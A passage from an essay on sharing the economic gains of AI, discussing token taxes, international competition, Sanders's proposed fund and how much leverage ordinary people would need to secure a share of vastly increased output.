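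Competition can also make sharing harder. Drago and Laine argue that a country that taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income could fall behind countries that did not. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes a tax on AI use and urges governments to pass it while they still have an incentive to. The paper wrongly claims that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which weakens its case, but its advice about timing is consistent with Powell's model. People in countries without large AI companies would be in the worst position, because Sanders's fund would pay only Americans, and foreigners can't vote in American elections.

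The gains from AI may also be far larger than what factions divide after a civil war. Suppose AI increased America's yearly output tenfold, from about $30 trillion to $300 trillion. One per cent of that, $3 trillion, would pay every American nearly $9,000 a year. An owner who kept the other 99 per cent would be unwise to cancel the payment if doing so carried even a 2 per cent chance of losing everything. A little leverage might therefore protect a comfortable income, even if it could not protect an equal share. However, someone would still need that leverage. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, but only Oman's ruler spent much of it on the public.
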